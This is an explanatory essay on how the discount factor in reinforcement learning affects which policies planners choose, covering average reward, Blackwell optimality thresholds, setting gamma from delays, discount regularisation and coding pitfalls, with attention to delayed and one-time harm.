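*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is unsuitable for tasks that never end when the agent cannot store a separate action for every state.

Their argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy as one whose value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. This definition orders policies only partly, since one policy may be better from some states and worse from others. The partial ordering isn't a problem when a table can list an action for every state, because some policy is then best everywhere. Large problems, however, need function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. The formula may be unable to represent the policy that is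 best everywhere, and there may be no best policy among those it can represent.

Suppose a robot alternates between depots A and B, which look identical to its camera, so it has to follow the same rule at both. At A the front door yields 2 parcels and the back door none. At B the back door yields 3 and the front door none. With γ = 0.5, the values are:

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Average reward |
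|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Back door | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |

The front door is better from A and the back door from B. Picking a door at random doesn't help, because any shift of probability towards the front door raises the value from A and lowers it from B. So "the best representable policy" has no meaning here. (Above γ = 2/3 the back door is better from both depots, so a higher γ can sometimes remove the conflict.)

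To rank all policies, the designer needs a single number for each, such as a weighted average of its values across states. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by the share of time d(s) that the policy spends there in the long run. If the starting state is drawn with these probabilities, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward is g at every step. Hence

Σ d(s)V(s) = g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1−γ).

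For the front door, the average of 2.67 and 1.33 is 2, and multiplying by 1−γ gives its average reward, 1. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so this objective ranks policies by average reward for any γ. The same is true for any other weights on delay that have a finite sum, which hyperbolic weights do not. Under this objective, γ no longer expresses a preference and becomes a tuning parameter of the algorithm.

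Common algorithms do not maximise this objective, though. Q-learning, for example, estimates the discounted value of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate, so its choices depend on γ. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision. From state 0, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a later reward of 2, and either way it returns to state 0 and chooses again. If both loops are equally long, repeating them scales both returns by the same amount, so comparing the returns from one round is enough.

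The later reward arrives "after five time steps", which can be counted in two ways. If it arrives on the fifth step of the loop, its weight is γ⁴ and the preferred action changes at γ ≈ 0.841, where 2γ⁴ = 1. If it arrives five full steps after the immediate reward would have, its weight is γ⁵ and the preferred action changes at γ ≈ 0.871. Either way, going right earns twice as much per round, so it is always the better choice under average reward.

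### Scoring from the start state

One reply is that every agent has a start state, so the designer can score each policy by its expected discounted return from that state, or from a distribution of start states. This gives a single number per policy, which the designer can optimise.

Naik and colleagues answer that this puts too much weight on the early part of a long run. The agent may never see its start states again, and the states it meets later may be very different. For example, if the depot robot starts at A with γ = 0.5, the front door gets the highest score, and the robot then collects 1 parcel per step forever instead of 1.5. Using other fixed weights amounts to testing the agent on a different task with different starting points, and somebody has to supply those weights.

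This answer is persuasive for a machine that will run for years and whose first day hardly matters. It is much weaker when the designer worries about irreversible harm, because that happens on the way from the start to the long-run pattern. States that the agent passes through only a few times have d(s) = 0, so weighting by long-run visits leaves them out, while a score taken from the start state includes them. The title of the 2019 paper seems too strong, because discounted reinforcement learning is an optimisation problem once a start distribution is part of the task, and for safety it often should be.

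### Learning with average reward

Average reward alone does not tell an agent which states are better to be in, since in many MDPs it is the same from every state. Algorithms therefore also estimate a bias h(s), the expected total by which rewards from state s onwards exceed the average. When the best average is the same from every state, the optimal values satisfy

g + h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) ].

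The average-reward update does not multiply h(s′) by γ, so raising a guess of h by d in every state raises the result by d, whereas a discounted update would raise it by only γd. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026), the average-reward update for evaluating a policy is not a contraction under any measure of distance. The paper also lists resulting weaknesses in the theory of temporal-difference learning, which improves value estimates by comparing successive predictions. Some convergence proofs exclude the simple case of a table of values, others allow separate runs to settle on different answers, and others give error bounds that depend explicitly on the problem's dimension.

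The guarantees are improving. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, show that Q-learning can estimate the best average reward to within ε from a number of samples that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

(states) × (actions) × (span of h)³/ε³,

where the span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias under the optimal policy. Halving the error thus takes about eight times as many samples. An earlier guarantee for a similar method involved fifth powers, and so does their own result for finding a good policy rather than just estimating the average. Their algorithm still uses a discount factor internally, which it changes on a schedule during training.

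The proof assumes that the MDP is weakly communicating, which means that, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, the agent can get from any state to any other. The canal robot's problem fails this condition because the robot can't get out of the water. Many other problems with irrecoverable states, the kind safety engineers care about most, fail it too.

Irrecoverable states can also make average reward jump when the policy changes only slightly. A robot that never takes the towpath averages 1, but one that takes it with any fixed probability above zero eventually sinks and averages 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, warn that such jumps can make it inefficient to improve a policy in small steps. A robot that takes the towpath once in a thousand rounds scores no better than one that takes it every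 round, so taking it less often doesn't raise the robot's average unless it stops completely.

In deep reinforcement learning, a common compromise is reward centering, which keeps γ but subtracts an estimate of the average reward. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) applies it to simulated control tasks that never end, and performance still falls in some of them when γ is large. The paper also reports that when the environment has to reset the agent after a failure, performance can depend significantly on which transition carries the penalty. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces the first average-reward algorithms that learn a whole distribution rather than only a mean, which a designer would need to examine bad cases.

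### Harm that happens only once

A single loss of size C lowers the average reward over T steps by C/T, which goes to zero as T grows. Average reward therefore gives no weight to a harm that happens once and leaves later rewards unchanged. Grand-Clément and Petrik make the more general point that rewards collected in finite time do not affect the average return.

Suppose a robot can move to a new district where it will deliver 1.001 parcels per round instead of 1, but it will certainly hit a passer-by on the way, for which the designer has set a penalty of a million parcels. Moving gives the higher average reward, however large the finite penalty, because a one-time penalty does not change the long-run average. For the same reason, a limit on average cost would not prevent the move.

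Average reward does account for permanent losses. The axle break after 7,000 rounds came too late to deter a planner with γ = 0.999, but it brings the average down to 0, so an average-reward planner refuses the shortcut however late the break comes. Recurring harm also lowers the average, in proportion to its frequency.

Average reward fails in another way if the process is bound to end. If the robot's employer has an unavoidable 0.1% chance of closing in each round, both routes average 0, because deliveries eventually stop whatever the robot does. Total reward still distinguishes the routes, because here it equals the discounted return at γ = 0.999, which strongly favoured the pavement. A designer who expects the process to end should include the ending in the model and use total reward.

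One way to account for harm that happens only once is to choose the policy with the highest bias among those with the same average reward. Mahadevan's 1996 survey, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found that several learning algorithms provably maximised the average reward, but none could reliably find the policy with the highest bias among those that did.

### Blackwell optimality

A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1, makes that selection automatically. Dewanto and Gallagher explain why in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), using an expansion that goes back to Blackwell:

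V(s) = g(s)/(1−γ) + h(s) + e(s),

where e(s) vanishes as γ approaches 1. Close to 1 the first term dominates, so a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward. Between policies with equal averages, the bias decides. In the 1960s Arthur Veinott defined a ladder of criteria, called n-discount optimality, that runs from average reward (n = −1) through bias (n = 0) to full Blackwell optimality.

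This improves safety less than it might seem to, because the harm counts only as a tie-breaker. In the example of the new district, the extra 0.001 parcels per round are worth 0.001/(1−γ) in total. Once γ exceeds about 1 − 10⁻⁹, that outweighs the million-parcel penalty, so the Blackwell-optimal policy is to move. A sufficiently patient planner will accept any finite harm for a permanent increase in reward per round, however small.

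Every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Under a fixed policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies at that state are either equal for every γ or cross only finitely many times. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, their ranking at each state stops changing once γ passes some threshold below 1.

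Before that last crossing, the ranking can reverse more than once. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a planner that chooses once among three actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 immediately. Action 2 gives a reward of 0, then 6, then −8. Action 3 gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9.

| γ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | action 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.78 | action 2 |
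| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | actions 1 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 | action 1 |

Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.4 makes the planner choose the action that ends in a large loss. At 0.4, the reward of 6 is discounted little enough to make the action attractive, but the later loss of 8 is still discounted too heavily to prevent the choice. A higher γ is therefore not always safer, even when all the harm comes late.

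In the table, action 1 is Blackwell-optimal and stays optimal from γ = 0.5 upwards. But at γ = 0.75 action 3 is also optimal, so a solver could return it even though it is not Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which here is 0.75. They also prove that the better of two policies can change any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. Getting the same policy at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that γ is high enough.

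### How close to 1 is close enough

The Blackwell discount factor depends on the very dynamics that the designer may not know. If each towpath round sinks the robot with probability p, the two routes score the same when

1/(1−γ) = 2/(1 − (1−p)γ), which gives γ = 1/(1+p).

The threshold is 0.980 for p = 2%, 0.999 for p = 0.1%, and 0.999999 for p = one in a million. The rarer the accident, the higher γ must be for the planner to avoid it, and the longer it takes to observe one. Naik and colleagues object to simply raising γ towards 1 for this reason, and because most learning algorithms become less stable near 1.

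The threshold can be bounded without solving the problem. *The Complexity of Solving Stochastic Games on Graphs* (Andersson and Miltersen, 2009) does this for a class of two-player games, of which MDPs are the one-player case. Grand-Clément and Petrik later derived a bound specifically for MDPs, which requires only that rewards and probabilities be rational. They treat the threshold as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, then apply a theorem on how close two such roots can be. For the canal robot, their formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy once 1−γ is below about 1.7 × 10⁻³⁴, although the true threshold is γ = 0.98, where 1−γ is 0.02.

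Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, improved on this, and Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improved on it again and corrected a missing condition in one of the 2025 results. The newest bound compares only policies that differ in a single state. With n states, whole-number rewards of size at most W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M, it guarantees Blackwell optimality when

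γ/(1−γ) > 4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the canal robot, n = 2, W = 2 and M = 50, so the right-hand side is 1,200 and any γ above 0.9992 will do. That is a usable number.

The bound quickly becomes unusable as the problem grows. With ten states, probabilities in whole percentages and rewards no larger than 1, it requires 1−γ to be below about 5 × 10⁻²², and such a γ rounds to 1 in standard double-precision arithmetic.

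Most of this growth is unavoidable, because some problems need a γ that close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one, and reversing the signs of its rewards turns it into a safety problem with the same threshold. An operator receives a reward of 1 each time it skips a check. Skipping the check leads to disaster only if three safeguards then fail in a row, each with probability 1/100, and the disaster brings a reward of −1 at every step forever. Doing the check is safe and brings a reward of 0. This problem has only four states, yet a planner skips the check unless γ exceeds about 0.999999. Each further safeguard of the same kind adds two more nines to the threshold.

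All these bounds take the transition probabilities as given. Allamigeon and colleagues note that M arises naturally when a designer estimates the probabilities as frequencies in a data set. But if the true chance of sinking is one in a thousand, a log of 1,000 towpath rounds has a 37% chance of containing no sinkings. The estimated probability of sinking is then zero, and in that model the towpath is the better route for every γ.

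## Setting the value of the discount factor

The Blackwell thresholds depend on transition probabilities, which designers often know poorly. Designers usually know more about delays, such as how long a cracked axle lasts or how soon a relapse follows a missed dose, and they can set a first value for γ from delays alone.

### From the longest delay to a factor

1. List the consequences that matter, and find the longest delay between an action and one of them.
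2. Divide that delay by the length of one decision step, which gives n steps.
3. Choose the share w of its weight that the consequence should keep.
4. Set γ = w^(1/n). For long delays, 1−γ is close to ln(1/w)/n.

| Delay in steps | γ that keeps half the weight | γ that keeps 90% | Weight left at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9931 | 0.9989 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 0.99989 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.999931 | 0.999989 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴² % |

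The last column shows the effect of keeping a customary value. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) points out that 0.99 is common for simulated robots, yet it reduces a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away to about 0.00004.

The share w of its weight that a late harm should keep is a judgement. If w is one half, a late harm has to be more than twice as large as an early gain to outweigh it. A common shortcut is to set the effective horizon equal to the longest delay, which leaves a harm at that delay with about 37% of its weight. A larger penalty can make up for some of the lost weight, but it causes other problems.

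For the axle that breaks after 500 rounds, a delivery at the time of the break keeps half its weight if γ = 0.9986. The deliveries lost after the break are then worth 361 parcels today, compared with 0.66 of a parcel at γ = 0.99. Most of the robot's other mistakes cause losses within a few rounds, so a designer who based the discount factor on the typical delay would have chosen a much lower value and failed to account for the axle.

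Solving the problem at several values of γ around the result is a useful check, because a partial increase in γ can make a plan worse, as it did in Grand-Clément and Petrik's three-action example. The procedure also requires a limit on how late a harm can arrive. Without one, no γ below 1 guarantees that the harm keeps a given share of its weight.

### The length of a step

Let Δt be the duration of one step and τ the time over which a reward's weight falls to 1/e, or 37%. Then

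γ = exp(−Δt/τ).

A discount factor of 0.99 gives a τ of about 10 seconds if the agent makes 10 decisions a second, but only 1 second if it makes 100.

| Decisions per second | τ at γ = 0.99 | γ for τ = 10 seconds | γ for τ = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 s | 0.905 | 0.99972 |
| 10 | 10 s | 0.990 | 0.999972 |
| 100 | 1 s | 0.999 | 0.9999972 |

Suppose engineers upgrade a van's controller from 10 to 100 decisions a second but leave γ at 0.99. At 15 metres per second, the distance the van covers within its horizon falls from 150 metres to 15. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop. The controller therefore gives little weight to a collision until the van is too close to stop in time.

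To keep the same horizon, the engineers should raise the old factor to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. Here that is 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999. They should also divide any reward that the van earns on every step by ten, because there are now ten times as many steps, but leave the one-off penalty for a collision unchanged. If they don't scale down the per-step reward, the collision penalty will be only a tenth as large as before relative to the reward for a second of ordinary driving.

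Longer time steps allow a lower discount factor for the same horizon. If an agent repeats each action k times, a factor of γ per decision amounts to γ^(1/k) per original step. With k = 10, a factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about 95 original steps. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) found that a lower γ with a larger k consistently beat a high γ without repetition at a similar horizon, although the best k varied between tasks. However, the agent cannot react to anything while it is repeating an action, which is a disadvantage for safety.

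### What a high factor costs

A high factor slows the convergence of Bellman updates, and it also amplifies errors. Suppose each update gets a value wrong by at most ε. The next value inherits γ times the error in the values it builds on, so the total error E satisfies E ≤ ε + γE, which gives

E ≤ ε/(1−γ).

An error of 0.1 per update can therefore become an error of 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999.

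Suppose the canal robot's fleet manager believes that 1% of towpath rounds end in the water, when the true figure is 2%. The towpath's estimated value is then too high by 8% at γ = 0.9, by 50% at γ = 0.99 and by 91% at γ = 0.999. A patient planner depends more on the accuracy of its model, because it applies the same wrong probability over many more rounds.

Errors in transition probabilities have an even larger effect in the worst case. They affect values that can be as large as r_max/(1−γ), so the total error can grow as 1/(1−γ)². Random errors in an estimated probability shrink only with the square root of the number of observations, so under a bound of this form, keeping the total error fixed takes data in proportion to 1/(1−γ)⁴. A horizon ten times as long then needs ten thousand times the data. Sharper analyses reduce the exponent from four to three, but the same increase in horizon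 still needs a thousand times the data.

The same trade-off appears when neural networks estimate the values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust the settings of a search algorithm while it ran. Larger factors helped the agents plan over long runs but made learning less stable. However, *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering γ is infeasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse, because an agent far from its only reward would then have almost nothing to learn from.

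### Solving for the exact best policy

When the designer has a complete model, the obstacle is computing time rather than data. A discounted MDP can be written as a linear program, which means optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. In the form given by Ye (2023), there is one variable for each action in each state, and it measures how often the planner takes that action, with later uses discounted. For a canal robot that starts in working order, the program is to maximise

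x₁ + 2x₂ subject to (1−γ)x₁ + (1−0.98γ)x₂ = 1, with x₁ and x₂ at least 0.

Here x₁ counts pavement rounds and x₂ counts towpath rounds. Using only pavement rounds gives a score of 1/(1−γ), and using only towpath rounds gives 2/(1−0.98γ).

The discount factor appears in the coefficients, so it can affect how long a solver takes. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however many digits the coefficients have. For an MDP, the size is the number of states and actions.

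Ye (2005), in *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem*, gave an algorithm that achieves this when γ is fixed. Its bound for n states, with a constant number of actions in each, is proportional to

n⁴ (log 1/(1−γ) + log n).

The dependence on γ is mild, since raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 only triples the first logarithm. But the method is complicated, and practitioners mostly use two older ones. Howard's policy iteration can change the action in many states at once. George Dantzig's simplex method, in its original form, changes one action at a time and picks the change that looks best.

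In 2011 Yinyu Ye proved that both of these methods are strongly polynomial for any fixed γ. This was surprising because the same simplex rule can take exponentially many steps on a general linear program. However, the bound on the number of iterations grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so it is weak at γ = 0.999999. Ian Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, removed the dependence on γ for MDPs in which every action has only one possible outcome, which excludes any problem with random accidents. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, made exact solution faster by reducing it to two easier tasks, finding approximately optimal values and evaluating policies.

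In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Because every discounted MDP is a linear program, the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve one now has a bound that does not depend on γ. In principle, a designer can solve a known MDP exactly even at the extreme discount factors that guarantee Blackwell optimality.

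The other result concerns paths along the edges of a polyhedron, the shape that a linear program's constraints define. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that some polyhedra have two corners that no short path joins. This does not affect discounted MDPs, because the corners of an MDP's polyhedron correspond to policies, and changing one state's action at a time leads from any policy to any other in at most as many moves as there are states.

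The new algorithm removes the theoretical reason to avoid a high γ when the model is small and known, but it changes little in practice for most designers. It requires every transition probability, and most learning problems have far too many states to list. It also does not reduce the data needed to estimate those probabilities. A discount factor that rounds to 1 in double precision still requires exact fractions or many more digits.

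### Training with a lower factor

Engineers often train an agent with a lower discount factor than the one they use to evaluate it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, in deep reinforcement learning, training with a factor below 1 generally gives much more stable results than training with γ = 1, even when the objective has no discounting.

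Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explained in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) why a lower discount factor can help even when computing time is unlimited. They distinguished the evaluation factor γ_eval, which the task fixes, from the planning factor γ, which the designer may choose. If the planner estimates its model from few observations, a long horizon lets it fit its plan to chance patterns in the data, much as a complicated curve can fit noise.

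Their argument counts the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, given fixed rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one, as long as no rewards tie, because the planner just takes the largest immediate reward in each state. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and near 1 it includes almost every policy. A lower γ thus gives the planner fewer policies to choose from by mistake. With n observations of each action in each state and rewards between 0 and r_max, the loss from planning with γ is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

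r_max (γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2r_max/(1−γ)²) √( ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n) ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the price of looking less far ahead and falls as γ rises. The second comes from errors in the model and grows with γ, but it shrinks as data accumulates.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, judging every policy at γ_eval = 0.99. The best planning factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65 with 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each, and it rose with the amount of data. They also chose γ by cross-validation, planning on one part of the data and scoring the policy, at γ_eval, on a model estimated from the rest. This did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at each amount of data. They warned that a small validation set can make a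 myopic policy look good, because a model built from few observations contains too little randomness.

None of this protects against late harm. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the first term of the bound 90 r_max. The highest possible value is 100 r_max, so a planner could lose 90% of it and still satisfy the bound. The random MDPs had little delayed harm, because each action could lead to five of the ten states and the effects of a bad choice soon faded. A discount factor of 0.5 works well there but would be disastrous in the cracked axle example.

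Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed what a lower factor does inside temporal-difference learning. Each update moves V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). Multiplying this by γ_eval/γ gives

(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval−γ)/γ) V(s).

This is an update at the intended factor, with slightly larger rewards and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. The extra term is the effect of adding a penalty λV(s)² with λ = (γ_eval−γ)/(2γ), which is 0.05 when γ_eval is 0.99 and γ is 0.9. Such penalties, called regularisation, are a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise.

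In simulated control tasks, Amit and colleagues trained agents for 200,000 steps or fewer and scored the results without discounting. Factors around 0.99 worked best at 200,000 steps, and lower factors generally worked better with less data. The benefit of lowering the factor was smaller when the data covered the states unevenly. The form of the penalty is a safety concern because it shrinks estimates of large magnitude the most, and a state that leads to catastrophe has a large negative value.

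Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, found a more serious problem. They proved that planning with a factor γ_p below γ gives the same policy as keeping γ and mixing every estimated transition distribution with one shared distribution, which gets a share of

ε = (γ − γ_p)/γ.

The proof works because the shared distribution adds the same amount to the value of every action in every state, and adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy. Planning with a lower discount factor is therefore equivalent to planning as if all actions had more similar consequences than the data indicate.

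The mixing also adds the most imaginary data where it is least needed. A share of ε is equivalent to adding (γ−γ_p)/γ_p imaginary observations for each real one. Suppose a hospital's records contain 1,000 uses of a common drug and 10 of a rare one, and an analyst lowers the factor from 0.99 to 0.9. The common drug gets 100 imaginary observations and the rare one gets 1. Good practice would trust the 1,000 real cases and be more cautious about the 10. This matters in practice because Rathnam and colleagues list medicine, mobile health and education among the fields where a reduced or zero planning factor is common.

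In tests on 5,000 data sets in each of three small environments, adding a fixed number of imaginary observations per action gave clearly better policies than lowering the discount factor in two environments and similar ones in the third. A mixing share derived separately for each action in each state, which falls as observations accumulate, gave results close to or better than those of the best single setting, without any tuning. In a simulation of chemotherapy for brain tumours, it again came near the best result, while a badly chosen single setting did much worse. A version for agents that learn values without a model performed poorly.

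Another approach is to learn a different factor for each state. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to output a factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for the current state. Training the network simply to reduce the error r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s) fails because γ(s) multiplies part of its own target, so the network can reduce the error just by giving later values less weight. In a test, this method gave nearly the same factor, about 0.911, in every state.

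AdaGamma instead compares r + γ(s)V(s′) with a return measured over five steps, using a separate reference factor that the network cannot change directly. The learned factors then averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states. Wang and colleagues added the method to two widely used learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, and compared the results with versions whose discount factor was fixed at 0.99. On a task in which a simulated robot seeks goals among hazards, the average safety cost fell from 52.5 to 29.4 with SAC and from 51.3 to 41.8 with PPO, and rewards rose slightly. But these averages come from five training runs, with standard deviations from 19 to 41, so they are at most weak evidence that the method lowers safety cost.

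AdaGamma also had a four-week live trial on the Chinese delivery platform JD Logistics, where it chose coupons for half of about a million users. It produced more orders per user than ordinary SAC at almost the same subsidy rate. Neither result shows that AdaGamma handles delayed harm. It tends to learn a lower factor in states where the next transition predicts later outcomes poorly, and in some of those states a designer will most want the agent to look ahead.

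### When a lower factor scores better

A lower discount factor in training can seem right even when the task has no discounting and depends on planning far ahead. Li and colleagues built three simulated robot tasks to study this. In PointTSP, the robot visits 15 zones as quickly as it can. In TimedTSP, each zone also has a deadline, and missing one ends the run. In ColourMatch, the robot changes the colours of six zones until they match. Each run has a new layout and lasts up to 2,000 steps. Small rewards along the way ensure that ordinary algorithms can learn something.

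In one experiment, PPO agents were trained with discount factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, then all scored on total reward without discounting. Lower factors gave better final scores on all three tasks, even though only γ = 1 matched the objective. This happened because, without discounting, total reward varied far more from run to run as the horizon grew, and the value estimates became unreliable.

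Li and colleagues then changed how PPO estimates values. Their version predicts both the mean and the variance of the return and learns more cautiously from states where the variance is high. They also built a hierarchical agent in which one policy, which uses no discounting, picks the next zone and another drives there.

| Agent | PointTSP | TimedTSP | ColourMatch | TimedTSP scored at γ = 0.99 |
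|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, γ = 0.99 | 23.48 | 14.15 | 16.45 | 1.12 |
| Modified PPO, γ = 1 | 23.36 | 16.19 | 16.33 | 0.67 |
| Hierarchical, γ = 1 | 24.24 | 21.95 | 18.95 | 0.91 |

With the modified estimator, γ = 1 did about as well as 0.99 on two tasks and better on the one with deadlines. In a difficult TimedTSP layout, two zones were about to expire at the start. Every run of the modified agent with γ = 1 went straight to them. Agents trained at 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most of their runs soon failed. These agents still scored higher than the others on discounted reward (last column), so they had learned their training objective well.

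A better score with a lower discount factor is therefore weak evidence that the horizon is long enough. The learner may just be unable to learn well over a longer one. In that case, improving the value estimates or the agent's structure may help more than lowering γ. The original ranking also came from average scores, which can hide a particular kind of late failure, so designers should look for those failures directly.

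### When the code uses a different objective

The factor in a configuration file may not describe what training actually optimises. One common discrepancy arises in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases its expected return. For a discounted return from the start state, that direction is

E[ Σ γᵗ ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ,aₜ) ],

where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and Q is the action's discounted value. Many implementations leave out the γᵗ at the front but still use γ to compute Q.

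Leaving the weights γᵗ out of the update can change which policy the agent learns. For example, the robot that alternates between depots A and B has to use the same door at both. The front door earns 2 more than the back door at A and 3 less at B. If the robot starts at A with γ = 0.5, the weights add up to 1.33 for visits to A and 0.67 for visits to B. The correct update favours the front door by 2 × 1.33 − 3 × 0.67 = 0.67. Without the weights, both depots count equally and the update favours the back door.

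The back door has the higher average reward, so omitting the weights helps here. Omitting them also lets late decisions affect learning. With the weights at γ = 0.99, a decision at step 1,000 would have almost no influence. But this is not generally the same as training on average reward. Each action still gets credit only for its discounted consequences, so an injury 1,000 steps after the action that caused it has a weight of 0.00004.

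Time limits cause another discrepancy. Engineers usually cut training into episodes of manageable length, even if the real task continues. At a cut, the learning target should remain r + γV(s′), because the robot would have carried on. If the code treats the cut as a true ending, the target is only r, and the robot learns to expect no further reward.

Suppose the canal robot trains with γ = 0.999 in episodes of 50 rounds, and the code treats each cutoff as the end of the task. The robot learns to take the towpath, because it scores 62.3 over 50 rounds and the pavement scores 48.8. Over an endless task, however, the pavement scores about ten times as much as the towpath. Raising γ cannot correct this, because even with γ = 1 the towpath scores 63.6 over 50 rounds and the pavement scores 50.

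The opposite mistake, treating sinking as a time limit, is just as dangerous. The code then adds an estimated value for the sunk state, although the robot never collects any experience there to correct the estimate. The robot may therefore learn that it can keep making deliveries after it sinks. Code should record true endings and time limits separately, and a test with a known answer, such as this one, will show whether it does. A limit that is part of the task is different, as with the robots of Li and colleagues, which had a true limit of 2,000 steps and could observe how much time was left.

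When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, a step is usually one token (a word or part of a word), so a factor of 0.99 would give an effective horizon of 100 tokens, far shorter than many chains of reasoning. Training for reasoning therefore often uses γ = 1 and a single reward at the end of the response. The episode still ends with the response, so whatever happens after a user acts on the answer has no weight unless the reward includes it.

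A discount factor slightly below 1 can shorten responses, since a correct answer is worth less the later it comes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses this approach and proves that, when the set of policies is finite, any finite collection of problems has a single Blackwell threshold below 1 that covers all of them.

Below that threshold, the model may learn to skip useful checks. Suppose a check of 1,000 tokens raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 95%. At γ = 0.9999, the delay multiplies the reward by 0.905, so the expected reward is 0.86 with the check and 0.90 without it, and training favours skipping the check. The check raises the expected reward only when γ exceeds about 0.99995. A longer check, or one that prevents a rarer error, needs an even higher discount factor, and the threshold for the training problems may be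 too low for the problems users bring later.

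## Sizing a penalty for harm that comes late

A designer who cannot raise γ far enough can increase the penalty for harm instead. The penalty needed depends on how many steps separate the decision from the harm, and on whether the harm comes before or after the gain. Lowering γ increases the penalty needed if the harm comes after the gain and reduces it if the harm comes first.

### Whether the gain or the harm comes first

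Suppose an action brings a gain G after g steps and a harm L after h steps. A planner takes the action if Gγᵍ is greater than Lγʰ, or equivalently if

G/L > γ^(h−g).

If the harm comes after the gain, h − g is positive, so lowering γ reduces the right-hand side and makes the planner more willing to act. For a gain of 1 now and a harm of 1,000 later, a planner with γ = 0.99 accepts the harm if it is at least 688 steps away. With γ = 0.9, 66 steps are enough.

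If the harm comes before the gain, h − g is negative, so lowering γ raises the right-hand side. This discounts the gain more than the harm, so a less patient planner is more cautious.

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) gives an example of this second case. In its WindyCliff task, an agent moves on a grid of 300 by 150 cells. The start and the goal are 20 columns apart on the bottom row, with a cliff between them. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while stepping onto the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. After each move, wind has a 0.5% chance of pushing the agent three cells towards the bottom row. Zhou and colleagues calculated the best route for a range of discount factors and found that it got longer as γ fell. At γ = 0.5 the route ran well away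 from the edge, while at γ = 0.99 it was shorter and riskier.

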